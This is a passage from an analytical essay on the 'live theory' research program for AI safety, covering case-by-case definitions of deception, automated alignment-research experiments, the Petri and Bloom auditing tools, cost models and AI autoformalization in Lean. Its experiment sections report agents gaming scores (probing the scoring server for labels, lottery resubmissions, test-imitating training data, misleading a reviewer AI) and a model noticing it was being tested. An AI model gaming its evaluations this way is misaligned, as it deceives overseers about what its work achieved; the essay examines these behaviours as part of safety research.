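Changing the parameters cannot turn one definition into the other. Raising 0.2 to 0.3 makes the first definition stricter towards the assistant, but it still requires a claim and an estimate of what the assistant thinks is true, neither of which the second definition uses. A team with only the first definition would therefore have nothing to measure on the exchange. The second definition also applies to the group as a whole, which matters because the agents that place the misleading orders are not the ones that profit. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* uses the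 term "diffuse deceptiveness" for the wider danger that AI systems cause harm together although each one seems safe alone.

### The middle period

Farr and colleagues limit their assumptions about AI to what they call a middle period, when AI is cheap and moderately capable. Sahil thinks people skip this period when they imagine the future. Every researcher would have AI "math agents" that turn informal requests into valid mathematics almost immediately. Besides helping with proofs, these agents would suggest definitions and models and develop a fair amount of original mathematics from them. But they would still need the kind of guidance a graduate student needs, because they couldn't tell by themselves which questions matter.

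*Autostructures* separates efficiency from both intelligence and autonomy and predicts that efficiency will improve most easily. The group also planned to test some of its expectations through forecasts. AI 2037, one of the three projects that Groundless (2025) advertised for early 2026, asked participants to make specific bets about whether AI will keep struggling to have "integrity" even as it becomes more intelligent. Whether existing AI systems do mathematics and safety research as the argument requires is an empirical question, separate from whether the argument is sound.

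Farr and colleagues don't count this as a proposal for autonomous AI scientists, because people still have the insights, choose which ones matter and describe the cases. In their proposal, AI replaces the step in which someone substitutes values into a formula. The group also wants people involved because one member, Adiga, worries that people who treat language models as answering machines will become passive and trust them too much.

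The division of labour is less clean than this suggests. Writing a definition for the exchange requires judging that cancelled orders are relevant and the agents' private beliefs aren't, which is the kind of judgement the agents supposedly can't make for themselves. The operator could mention cancellations in the application-prompt, but would then have done much of the hard thinking. Otherwise the AI has to notice them, and it may instead treat the case as a more familiar one, as Claude did when it took a classifier of satellite photographs for one of animals. So the proposal needs AI with enough judgement to find the important features of a case, but not enough to do the research without people.

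Such a period might be short. Sahil accepts this but thinks the period still deserves a lot of preparation, because what people build during it will affect what comes after. In a footnote to the opening talk, Sahil says "research methodological IDA" wouldn't be a bad summary of live theory, except that it leaves out the deeper changes in concepts. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to let people do more with the help of AI, train a new AI to match the result, and repeat. Farr and colleagues similarly leave the alignment problem itself to near-future researchers and hope to give them better concepts for it.

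### Sensitive to what?

Readers of Sahil's introduction liked many of the ideas but found the connection to alignment vague. One asked what exactly "sensitivity", a central word in the text, means. Another doubted that misaligned AI lacks sensitivity, because a superintelligent system with bad goals might be extremely sensitive to context and use what it notices to pursue those goals.

Sahil replied that being sensitive to something includes responding to it with care, as when people call a friend sensitive. In this sense, an AI that cares only about its own goals is insensitive to everyone else's. Sahil agreed that better knowledge of context can make things worse, and gave the example of a torture chamber designed for a particular person.

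The reader was willing to accept this use of the word but preferred another, perhaps "adaptability", for the ability to adjust to context whatever the purpose. The reader also noted that a person can understand exactly what someone means by "good" and do the opposite. This seems right, and it limits what we can expect from live theory. The numbered argument concerns only adaptability. If all of its premises are true, AI will be able to say what counts as deception in a chat or on an exchange, but this won't give any AI system a motive to be honest. And if the AI that writes the definitions has bad goals, it could use its skill at adapting them to write one that its own behaviour satisfies.

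Sahil wants live theory to help AI take on human values, and hopes researchers will one day have a usable "live definition" of sensitivity, even if no single formal definition covers it. But Sahil said the introduction gave very little detail about how to respond to the risks, and that the list of claims left out their relevance to risk.

More concretely, Farr and colleagues expect advanced AI to change the layers that researchers' tools depend on, for example by giving itself new tools or helping to design a new architecture. Safety methods would then have to adapt just as quickly. This is a good reason to want tests that researchers can refit in hours, and it doesn't depend on any special meaning of "sensitivity". Faster ways of retraining a probe would also meet this need, and Farr and colleagues don't claim that live theory is the only solution.

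### Is a theory-prompt an abstraction?

The notes on deception are abstract in the ordinary sense. They apply to many cases because they leave out details such as activations and share prices. Someone who writes one text for many unknown readers has to abstract to some extent, despite the slogan in *Autostructures*, "don't abstract, just scale specificity directly".

With a little effort, one can even write a formula that covers much of both definitions. Let K be some fact that the deceiver knows or controls and the audience doesn't know. Then deception occurs if

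belief without K ≠ belief with K

and the deceiver gains from the difference. For the assistant, K is its own estimate of whether the program works. For the trading group, K is how often it cancels orders. Unlike the two separate definitions, this formula has a consequence for both cases. If the audience already knows K and takes it into account, the two beliefs are the same, so full disclosure always prevents this kind of deception.

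A defender of live theory can reply that most of the work remains even with the formula, which doesn't specify what K is in a new case or how to measure anyone's beliefs. The formula also drops the condition that the assistant would have answered differently if it had nothing to gain, which distinguishes a deceptive reply from a mistake that happens to benefit the assistant. Adding this condition would make the formula hard to apply on the exchange, where the operator can't easily rerun the agents with different incentives.

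So we can still accept the narrower claim that a useful theory-prompt can contain more than any one formula with blanks to fill in. The broader claim, that an insight can spread without any common pattern, is much more doubtful. If the two definitions of deception had nothing in common, it would be hard to explain why both came from the same notes.

### Who decides that two definitions match?

This problem hardly arises with a conventional formula. Engineers can describe two different springs by putting different numbers into the same equation. But when AI writes two unrelated definitions, somebody has to judge whether both express the original insight.

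Suppose the trading agents learned by trial and error that placing and canceling orders was profitable, and they don't represent what other traders believe. The second definition still counts them as deceptive. Now suppose a chat assistant learned to write "I've fixed it" in the same way, because users rated that reply highly, and it has no internal estimate of whether the program works. The first definition doesn't apply to it, since there is no p to measure, even though both systems acquired their habits the same way. Perhaps the AI overlooked the note about honest mistakes when it wrote the definition for the exchange. Or perhaps motives matter less there, because an operator has to protect other traders from manipulation whatever caused it. A market regulator and a researcher who studies lying could easily disagree, and the theory-prompt doesn't settle which of them is right.

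Farr and Adiga both appeal to the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that experienced mathematicians think mostly by intuition and translate their ideas into rigorous arguments when they need to, "possibly incorrectly". Such a mathematician can usually find the error, because the same person has the intuition and understands the formal version. Live theory would separate these roles. The exchange operator may never have met the person who wrote the notes on deception, and may not be able to tell whether a plausible definition is faithful to the notes.

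Computer checks help only with part of this. *Sculpted Interaction*, a 2026 post by one of the developers of a Groundless prototype, discusses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is the one its author intended. In the post's example, AI-written code may prove only that 2 + 2 = 4, which is correct but has nothing to do with the original idea. The developers therefore leave it to the user to check that the theorem matches the idea.

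A theory-prompt could also come with test cases. Any definition would have to count the seller's painting over the damage as deception and the poker bluff as fair play. These cases would catch crude errors, but people mainly need a definition for cases they haven't already judged.

Different versions are much easier to compare when everyone agrees on the result they should produce. Sahil gives the example of a building regulation whose only requirement is that 90% of new houses withstand a once-in-a-century disaster. AI could then advise each builder according to local conditions. The advice might differ completely between an earthquake zone and a flood plain, but engineers could hold both to the same standard by estimating what share of houses would survive. Researchers have no comparable measure for deception. Sahil has said that live theory's replacement for proofs and exact correspondences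 is still under investigation.

### What the group has built

Most of the practical work so far has gone into interfaces. Groundless' *Research*, the group's list of its output, lists eight prototypes from the 2025 AI Safety Camp, while *Autostructures* reports ten. Three projects continued in a fellowship.

Adiga's Live Conversational Threads is the closest to live theory. The tool follows a research conversation and shows how the topics branch and connect. When users mark a promising idea, it writes a formal version of that idea for a particular context. Adiga expects the validity and quality of this mathematics to improve over time.

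Jayson Amati's project, first called Vibe Decoding and later Live Discernment, deals with judging the results. Manifund describes it as a way to help people notice AI output that is only superficially relevant. Aayush Kucheria and Kuil Schoneveld built Soloware, a platform where people can share ways of viewing a text. *Visualizing a Platform for Live World Models* presents a related prototype, which is meant to let formal models more closely match the ideas of the person who makes them.

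In 2026 another team from the camp built the Metaformalism Copilot, the prototype that *Sculpted Interaction* describes. A user gives it a paper, a conversation or a rough idea. The AI splits this into definitions and claims and draws a diagram of how they depend on each other. It then writes each one as precise but readable mathematics, which the user can correct, and translates the result into Lean for checking. For claims about the world, it searches the academic literature and proposes changes that the user must approve one by one.

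The developer who wrote the post says that the AI often fails to produce working Lean code and doesn't always split arguments finely enough. Costs can also add up because a single request to the model may contain 100,000 tokens, so the tool now shows an estimated price for each button. The developer has often found the tool helpful even without checking any proofs, and several friends have tried it.

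As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of live theory on a safety problem. *Autostructures* announced "Live Theory experiments" for the second half of the 2026 camp, but no results seem to be public. Groundless lists papers, talks, a workshop report and prototype demonstrations, but no case in which AI turned a theory-prompt about deception into a definition for a real system, and no comparison between such a definition and an ordinary probe.

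## Can AI do safety research case by case, and at what cost?

Live theory depends on AI being able to find a fix that works for a particular case. Anthropic tested this ability in two experiments, published in 2026, with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments. These agents worked more independently than Farr and colleagues have in mind. Nobody wrote them a theory-prompt, so they mostly had to find the insights as well as fit them to the case.

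### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment, from April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one to teach it. The weak model stands in for people, who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The teacher guessed which of two chat replies was better, and the student learned from these guesses, some of which were wrong.

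The team measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it learns from the correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, which means the teacher's mistakes barely lowered its score.

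In the experiment, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. The agents shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a server that returned only a score. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.75, discarded the half of the teacher's labels that looked least trustworthy. A label counted as more trustworthy if, for example, texts with similar activations in the student had the same label. Without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that even then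 they scored almost three times as high as the people.

The agents also cheated in ways no researcher had predicted. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. On a maths task, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, which was usually right. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. But agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could also try many random starting points and keep whichever scored best. The 0.97 result is therefore probably somewhat too high.

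The team got cleaner evidence by testing the best method on tasks the agents had not used to develop it. It scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse, because it relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

Finally, the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that its PGR was 0.78, well below the best. They suspect that they didn't extract a strong enough signal from Sonnet 4, and add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

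This is a failure of transfer rather than of case-by-case research. The researchers took an idea from a small model to Sonnet 4 and did not let the agents search for a new one there. A supporter of scaled specificity could reasonably say that they should have. But each attempt would have required training a much larger model, and the server would still have needed correct labels to score it. People may not have correct labels when they supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

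### Ten failures, one at a time

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner treated ten well-known alignment failures as separate cases in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, use test data, or submit a method that significantly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

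On each safety test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it has closed 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five such tests, and the researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean. For example, shares of 0.75 and 0.4 give √(0.75 × 0.4) ≈ 0.55. If any share is zero, so is the mean, so an agent can't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring another.

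| Failure | Small model | Share of gap closed | Larger model on which the method also helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking) | Qwen, 2 billion weights | 96% | Qwen, 4 billion |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma, 2 billion | 82% | Gemma, 9 billion |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | Qwen, 2 billion | 79% | Qwen, 4 billion |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | Phi, 3.8 billion | 67% | Olmo, 7 billion |
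| Social bias | Olmo, 7 billion | 60% | Phi, 14 billion |
| Privacy violation | Phi, 3.8 billion | 57% | Phi, 14 billion |
| Power seeking | Llama, 3 billion | 41% | Phi, 14 billion |
| Claims that a source doesn't support | Llama, 3 billion | 40% | Llama, 8 billion |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo, 7 billion | 39% | Phi, 14 billion |
| Sycophancy | Qwen, 2 billion | 26% | Qwen, 4 billion |

The failures have different tests, so the table doesn't show that reward hacking is easier to fix than sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the small model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Using several tests during the search seems to have been important, because a method that agents developed against only one test did not generalise.

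The larger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many weights as the small ones, and in four cases they came from a different family. This is better transfer than many probes achieve, because a probe's coefficients are specific to one model's activations, while a training method can be run again on the new model to find suitable changes to its weights.

The agents' recipes were mostly familiar. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a paper from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the literature review reduced the share closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. So the agents did fit fixes to cases, as Farr and colleagues hope AI will, but they started from general methods that other people had already published.

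### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the agents. A person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing its score, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure and kept the best. Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates the result. If someone scored 150 equally good methods with a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, but an agent with that problem could adjust its method and try again.

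The most striking figures also compare different things. On deception, Anthropic says that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the first figure averages the agents' best methods over several runs, while the second averages the proposals of six people. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison of agents and humans.

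The total costs also differ by much less than the hourly rates. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour, about 37 times as much. But five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding processors, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. Anthropic still gained an advantage, because it got a long search with feedback for about the price of one human proposal.

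On these problems, agent teams performed about equally well in 30 runs that started from one researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. This is perhaps the most awkward result for live theory, because Farr and colleagues expect people to supply the insights that AI adapts. However, all the teams had read the same published work and could test their ideas within half an hour. Human insight might matter more for a failure that nobody has written about or learned to measure.

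### Sixty hours on an early Opus 4.8

The August report also includes a test much closer to practice. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, so the setup resembles one in which each generation of AI helps align the next. To limit the resources each attempt needed, Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not new training methods.

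Fixing one failure can make another worse, so the agent had to reduce all ten together. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 training examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The agent searched directly on the target model, which nobody had done with Sonnet 4 in April, and this time the improvement was large.

This doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace production training. The checkpoint had already received some training on alignment-related data. The agent spent its 60 hours improving scores on the same kind of simulated audit that produced the 65%, while production training has many other aims. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring the old behaviour back.

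Throughout the August study, the agents worked only on failures that somebody could already measure, using tests that are imperfect substitutes for behaviour in real use. A failure may have no test because it is new, or because it was too rare in earlier models for anyone to write one. The methods may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 research transcripts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated the tests, and eight involved attempts to mislead the AI that reviewed proposals (some transcripts fell into more than one group). None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of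 the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. It warns that future models may not, which would make it harder to trust AI with this work.

### Research tasks without a ready-made score

In both experiments, the agents had a number to improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company uses coding agents, covers a wider range of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

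Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March could partly reflect better choices of task. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement.

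Agents that are cheap by the hour can also lead to large bills, because people respond to the low price by using many more hours. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, twice what Anthropic paid a person for eight hours in the August experiment.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgement more directly, but only the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. A model or a human expert designed experiments for a fixed problem, such as protecting a model against adversarial prompts. The same coding agent carried out all the experiments, so that good programming could not hide poor choices. Across eight tasks, the study compared how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given score.

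Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task. It would need about 17 hours on a processor for work that took the expert 40. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert, most of it presumably salary.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check this variation. *TasteVal* also includes versions of four tasks without the scoring function, so models had to build their own measure of progress. On these, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With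 only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance, and 0.54 probably understates the model's relative efficiency because the experts had kept their scoring function. Still, the drop suggests that much of the agents' skill depends on somebody having already defined success.

*rTaste* (2026), a benchmark of early research judgement, cites studies in which agents reported results that did not match their own code. Choosing which problem to work on is even harder to score. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals and recorded which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. It estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences only 77% of the time.

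### How Petri and Bloom produce tests

To help with checking as well as searching, AI needs to produce tests that suit each model. Anthropic's Petri and Bloom already do this for behaviour, without using the model's activations.

A Petri audit starts with a seed, a short instruction in ordinary language. The instruction might be to test whether a model will hide a costly mistake from its employer. An AI auditor turns the seed into a situation, for instance by inventing a company and giving the target model a fake email account. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, create imitation tools, make up their results, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Another AI then reads the whole transcript and scores it for various kinds of misbehaviour.

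The auditor responds to what the target does, so two models usually get different conversations from the same seed. If one confesses immediately, the auditor can rewind the conversation and change the scenario so that confessing has worse consequences. The scores remain comparable because the judge uses the same criteria for both. Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

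Bloom examines a single behaviour more thoroughly. It first works out what the researcher's description of the behaviour means, and then invents many scenarios likely to provoke it. Next, it runs these scenarios on the target while simulating the user and any tools. In the last stage, Anthropic explains, a judge scores each transcript and another AI analyses the whole set. The main result is the elicitation rate:

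elicitation rate = conversations with a score above a threshold / all conversations

If 12 of 100 conversations pass the threshold, the rate is 12%. Changing the seed produces different scenarios, so a researcher can easily create a new set of tests.

Petri and Bloom are probably the best working examples of scaled specificity in AI safety. Their seeds are much like theory-prompts, but the tools turn them into situations and scores rather than definitions and formal models. They also fix the criteria the judge uses to decide what counts as misbehaviour, which live theory would leave open. Fixing these criteria makes it possible to compare two models.

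The tests can still fail if a model recognises that it is being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 did before its release. Anthropic has therefore added a classifier to Petri that examines the auditor's behaviour at each turn and helps keep it realistic. The company expects this to reduce even the suspicion that models don't mention, but has no concrete evidence of how large the effect is.

### When does a general theory pay for itself?

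These experiments make it possible to compare the costs of the two routes more exactly, by splitting the case-by-case work into search and checking. For N systems with the same failure, let F be the one-off cost of a general theory and a the cost of applying it to each system. Without a theory, a developer spends s on the search for each fix and v on checking that it works. The totals are:

general route = F + N·a

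specific route = N·(s + v)

To find the break-even point, set the two equal and collect the terms with N on one side, which gives F = N·(s + v − a). So the routes cost the same when

N = F / (s + v − a)

Above this number of systems, the general route is cheaper. If s + v is no greater than a, the general route never breaks even, because applying the theory to a system costs at least as much as studying that system from scratch.

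In this example with invented figures, the general route is a theory that costs $2 million to develop and $20,000 to apply to each system. The specific route costs $100,000 per system, $40,000 to find a fix and $60,000 to check it. The two routes cost the same at 2,000,000 / (100,000 − 20,000) = 25 systems. For 10 systems, the general route costs $2.2 million and the specific route $1 million. For 50, they cost $3 million and $5 million.

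| What AI makes ten times cheaper | Search and checking, per system | Applying the theory, per system | General route is cheaper for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $20,000 | 25 systems |
| Search | $64,000 | $20,000 | 45 systems |
| Search and applying the theory | $64,000 | $2,000 | 32 systems |
| Search, checking and applying the theory | $10,000 | $2,000 | 250 systems |
| All of these and developing the theory | $10,000 | $2,000 | 25 systems |

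Making the search ten times cheaper reduces the cost of the specific route by only 36%, because checking still costs $60,000. Even a free search would move the break-even point only to 50 systems. If checking cost $90,000 and the search $10,000, making the search ten times cheaper would save 9%.

AI should lower a as well, which moves the break-even point back towards the general route. If AI reduces every cost by the same factor, the point doesn't move, although both routes cost less. Farr and colleagues therefore need to show that AI lowers the cost of searching and checking by a larger factor than it lowers the costs of theory, not only that it makes case-by-case work less costly.

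That may well happen. Agents have improved quickly on tasks with a clear score, and nobody knows how to score progress towards a general theory of deception. The model also assumes that $2 million buys a theory that works. If the attempt succeeds only with probability p, and the developer otherwise falls back on the specific route, the expected cost of trying is

F + p·N·a + (1 − p)·N·(s + v)

This equals the cost of the specific route when N = F / (p·(s + v − a)). With a one in five chance of success, the break-even point rises from 25 systems to 125. But a theory might also help researchers anticipate failures that nobody would have found by studying present systems, and the formula leaves out this benefit.

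### Why checking may become the bottleneck

The April and August experiments greatly reduced s, but much of v came from work people did before the agents started. For the August study, researchers chose tests for each failure, validated them, and kept one test hidden from the agents. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with ideas and trying them to designing evaluations. Some of this work is shared, since one good test can be used on many systems. But tests become too easy as models improve, and Chen and colleagues say that people have to adapt tests to particular models.

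The cost of checking also depends on how often the AI's proposals fail. If each fix needs a full check and only a proportion q of them work, the average cost of getting one that works is

(s + v) / q

In the invented example, AI reduces the cost of the search to $4,000, while checking still costs $60,000. If half the AI's fixes fail, a working one costs $64,000 / 0.5 = $128,000 on average, which is more than the original $100,000 if the slower human search always produced a working fix. In practice, a quick test can eliminate many bad fixes, so only the promising ones need the full check. This is how the August agents could make 150 attempts. The approach works well if the quick test reliably predicts the result of the full check, which it won't do if agents learn to pass it without solving the problem.

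Checking for rare failures takes many trials, however easy each trial becomes to run. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each occasion, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this below 5%, a team needs about 3/p trials. It takes 300 clean trials to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 100, and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use and that the judge catches every failure.

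AI can run those trials through tools like Petri, so checking will get cheaper too. Researchers can measure how much an auditing method misses by trying it on models whose faults they already know. In March 2026, Anthropic released 56 language models with deliberately hidden behaviours for this purpose. These tests are less reliable for the failures that matter most, those that arise by themselves, because implanted behaviours may be easier or harder to find.

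Some evidence suggests that checking the agents' work is still manageable. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. In the August experiment, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, which made it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. But Wen and colleagues expect solutions to become harder to verify if researchers reward agents only for results.

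Time may limit case-by-case safety research more than money does. An agent could test a fix for sycophancy with half an hour of training and a few minutes of questions. But Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works independently for days, and then only in a few of many runs. Safety research on such failures could progress more slowly than research on making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

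## Can AI turn informal safety concepts into sound mathematics?

Mathematics is much easier to check than most safety research because a computer can verify every step of a proof. Live theory's "math agents" are supposed to produce both valid proofs and new definitions, with a person guiding them. By the end of 2026, AI was far better at proofs than Farr and colleagues had assumed. Its ability to produce good definitions is less clear, and live theory depends more on definitions than on proofs.

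### From a sentence to a checked proof

Autoformalization turns mathematics written in ordinary language into a version that a computer has checked. The original might be a sentence such as "If you subtract a number and then add it back, you get what you started with."

1. A person supplies the informal statement, often with a proof on paper.
2. AI translates the statement into a formal language such as Lean. Here it might write that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b.
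3. AI writes a formal proof, by translating the one on paper or finding its own. It can use anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.
4. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, goes through every step and accepts or rejects the result.

This attempt fails at the third step. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting them stops at zero. So 2 − 3 is 0, and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3 instead of 2. The translation looks right but is false, so no correct proof of it exists. AI could fix it by using integers, which include negative numbers, or by adding the condition that b is no larger than a.

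A translation can also be true but mean something else, and then nothing goes wrong. Suppose a developer wants to prove that an agent never exceeds its budget, and AI writes this as

budget − spent ≥ 0

If both amounts are natural numbers, budget − spent ≥ 0 is true of every agent, however much it spends, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0. An agent that spends €3 from a budget of €2 has 2 − 3 = 0 left, which satisfies the condition. Lean will accept a very short proof, and the developer will have a valid certificate for an agent that overspends. The correct statement is spent ≤ budget.

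People used to do all this work by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years. In 2026, Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic says it worked largely autonomously. Almost any researcher can now do smaller jobs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper.

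The kernel can have bugs too. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes several that AI helped find in Lean, including one that an OpenAI agent used to prove a contradiction in two different ways. Lean's developers fixed these bugs, and a cautious user can also run a proof through other checkers. But no checker would have caught the problem with the budget, because that proof was valid.

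### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had produced. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but someone who hears only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

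A statement is harder to check when it relies on new definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general family. He thinks the best evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition of one of these groups would make the list incomplete and the theorem false.

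So a known theorem can test a new definition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) applies a similar idea to translations by comparing what follows from them. If an agent can't overspend, then an agent with €2 can't spend €3. That conclusion doesn't follow from the translation budget − spent ≥ 0, so the test would expose the mistake. The method works well if people agree on what should follow, which they do for budgets but often don't for deception.

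Ordinary language can be ambiguous even in simple cases. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that people sometimes, but not always, use "positive" to include zero. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that a statement gets much of its meaning from the surrounding text and from unwritten conventions. They therefore built a benchmark of 460 items that matches each phrase with its formal counterpart, given the relevant context, and found these matches difficult to recover.

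*Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that reduces the reading by picking out the definitions that can affect a theorem's meaning and leaving out everything that matters only to its proof. For Axiom's theorem, this would leave thousands of lines to check instead of hundreds of thousands, but someone still has to read them and know what the theorem should mean.

### What the Riemann hypothesis shows about live theory

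On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

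There was little doubt about what the theorem meant, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities only had to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and two comparison tools did this automatically.

Farr and colleagues expected math agents to need the guidance a graduate student needs, but few graduate students could have helped much with the Riemann hypothesis. This strengthens their claim that AI will produce valid mathematics from informal requests. A researcher with a precise idea about deception may no longer need a collaborator who is good at proofs. Sahil's prediction that such help would become cheap and common also looks right, although some of the work is still slow.

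The same progress makes the proposed division of labour look less secure. According to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. OpenAI's models took an average of three hours per result, according to *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) likewise say in *Mathematics of the Future* that models can produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help.

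If AI can do this, the middle period that live theory is meant for may already be partly over. Still, at least some of these results answered questions that mathematicians had posed long before, as with Lech's conjecture, so they are weaker evidence that AI can decide which questions are worth asking.

### Proving and defining

Faster proofs speed up only part of a mathematician's work. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, says that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates that it raises overall productivity by only about 50%. Mathematicians also have to think of theorems worth proving and reorganise ideas to make them clearer, and AI is still bad at some of these steps.

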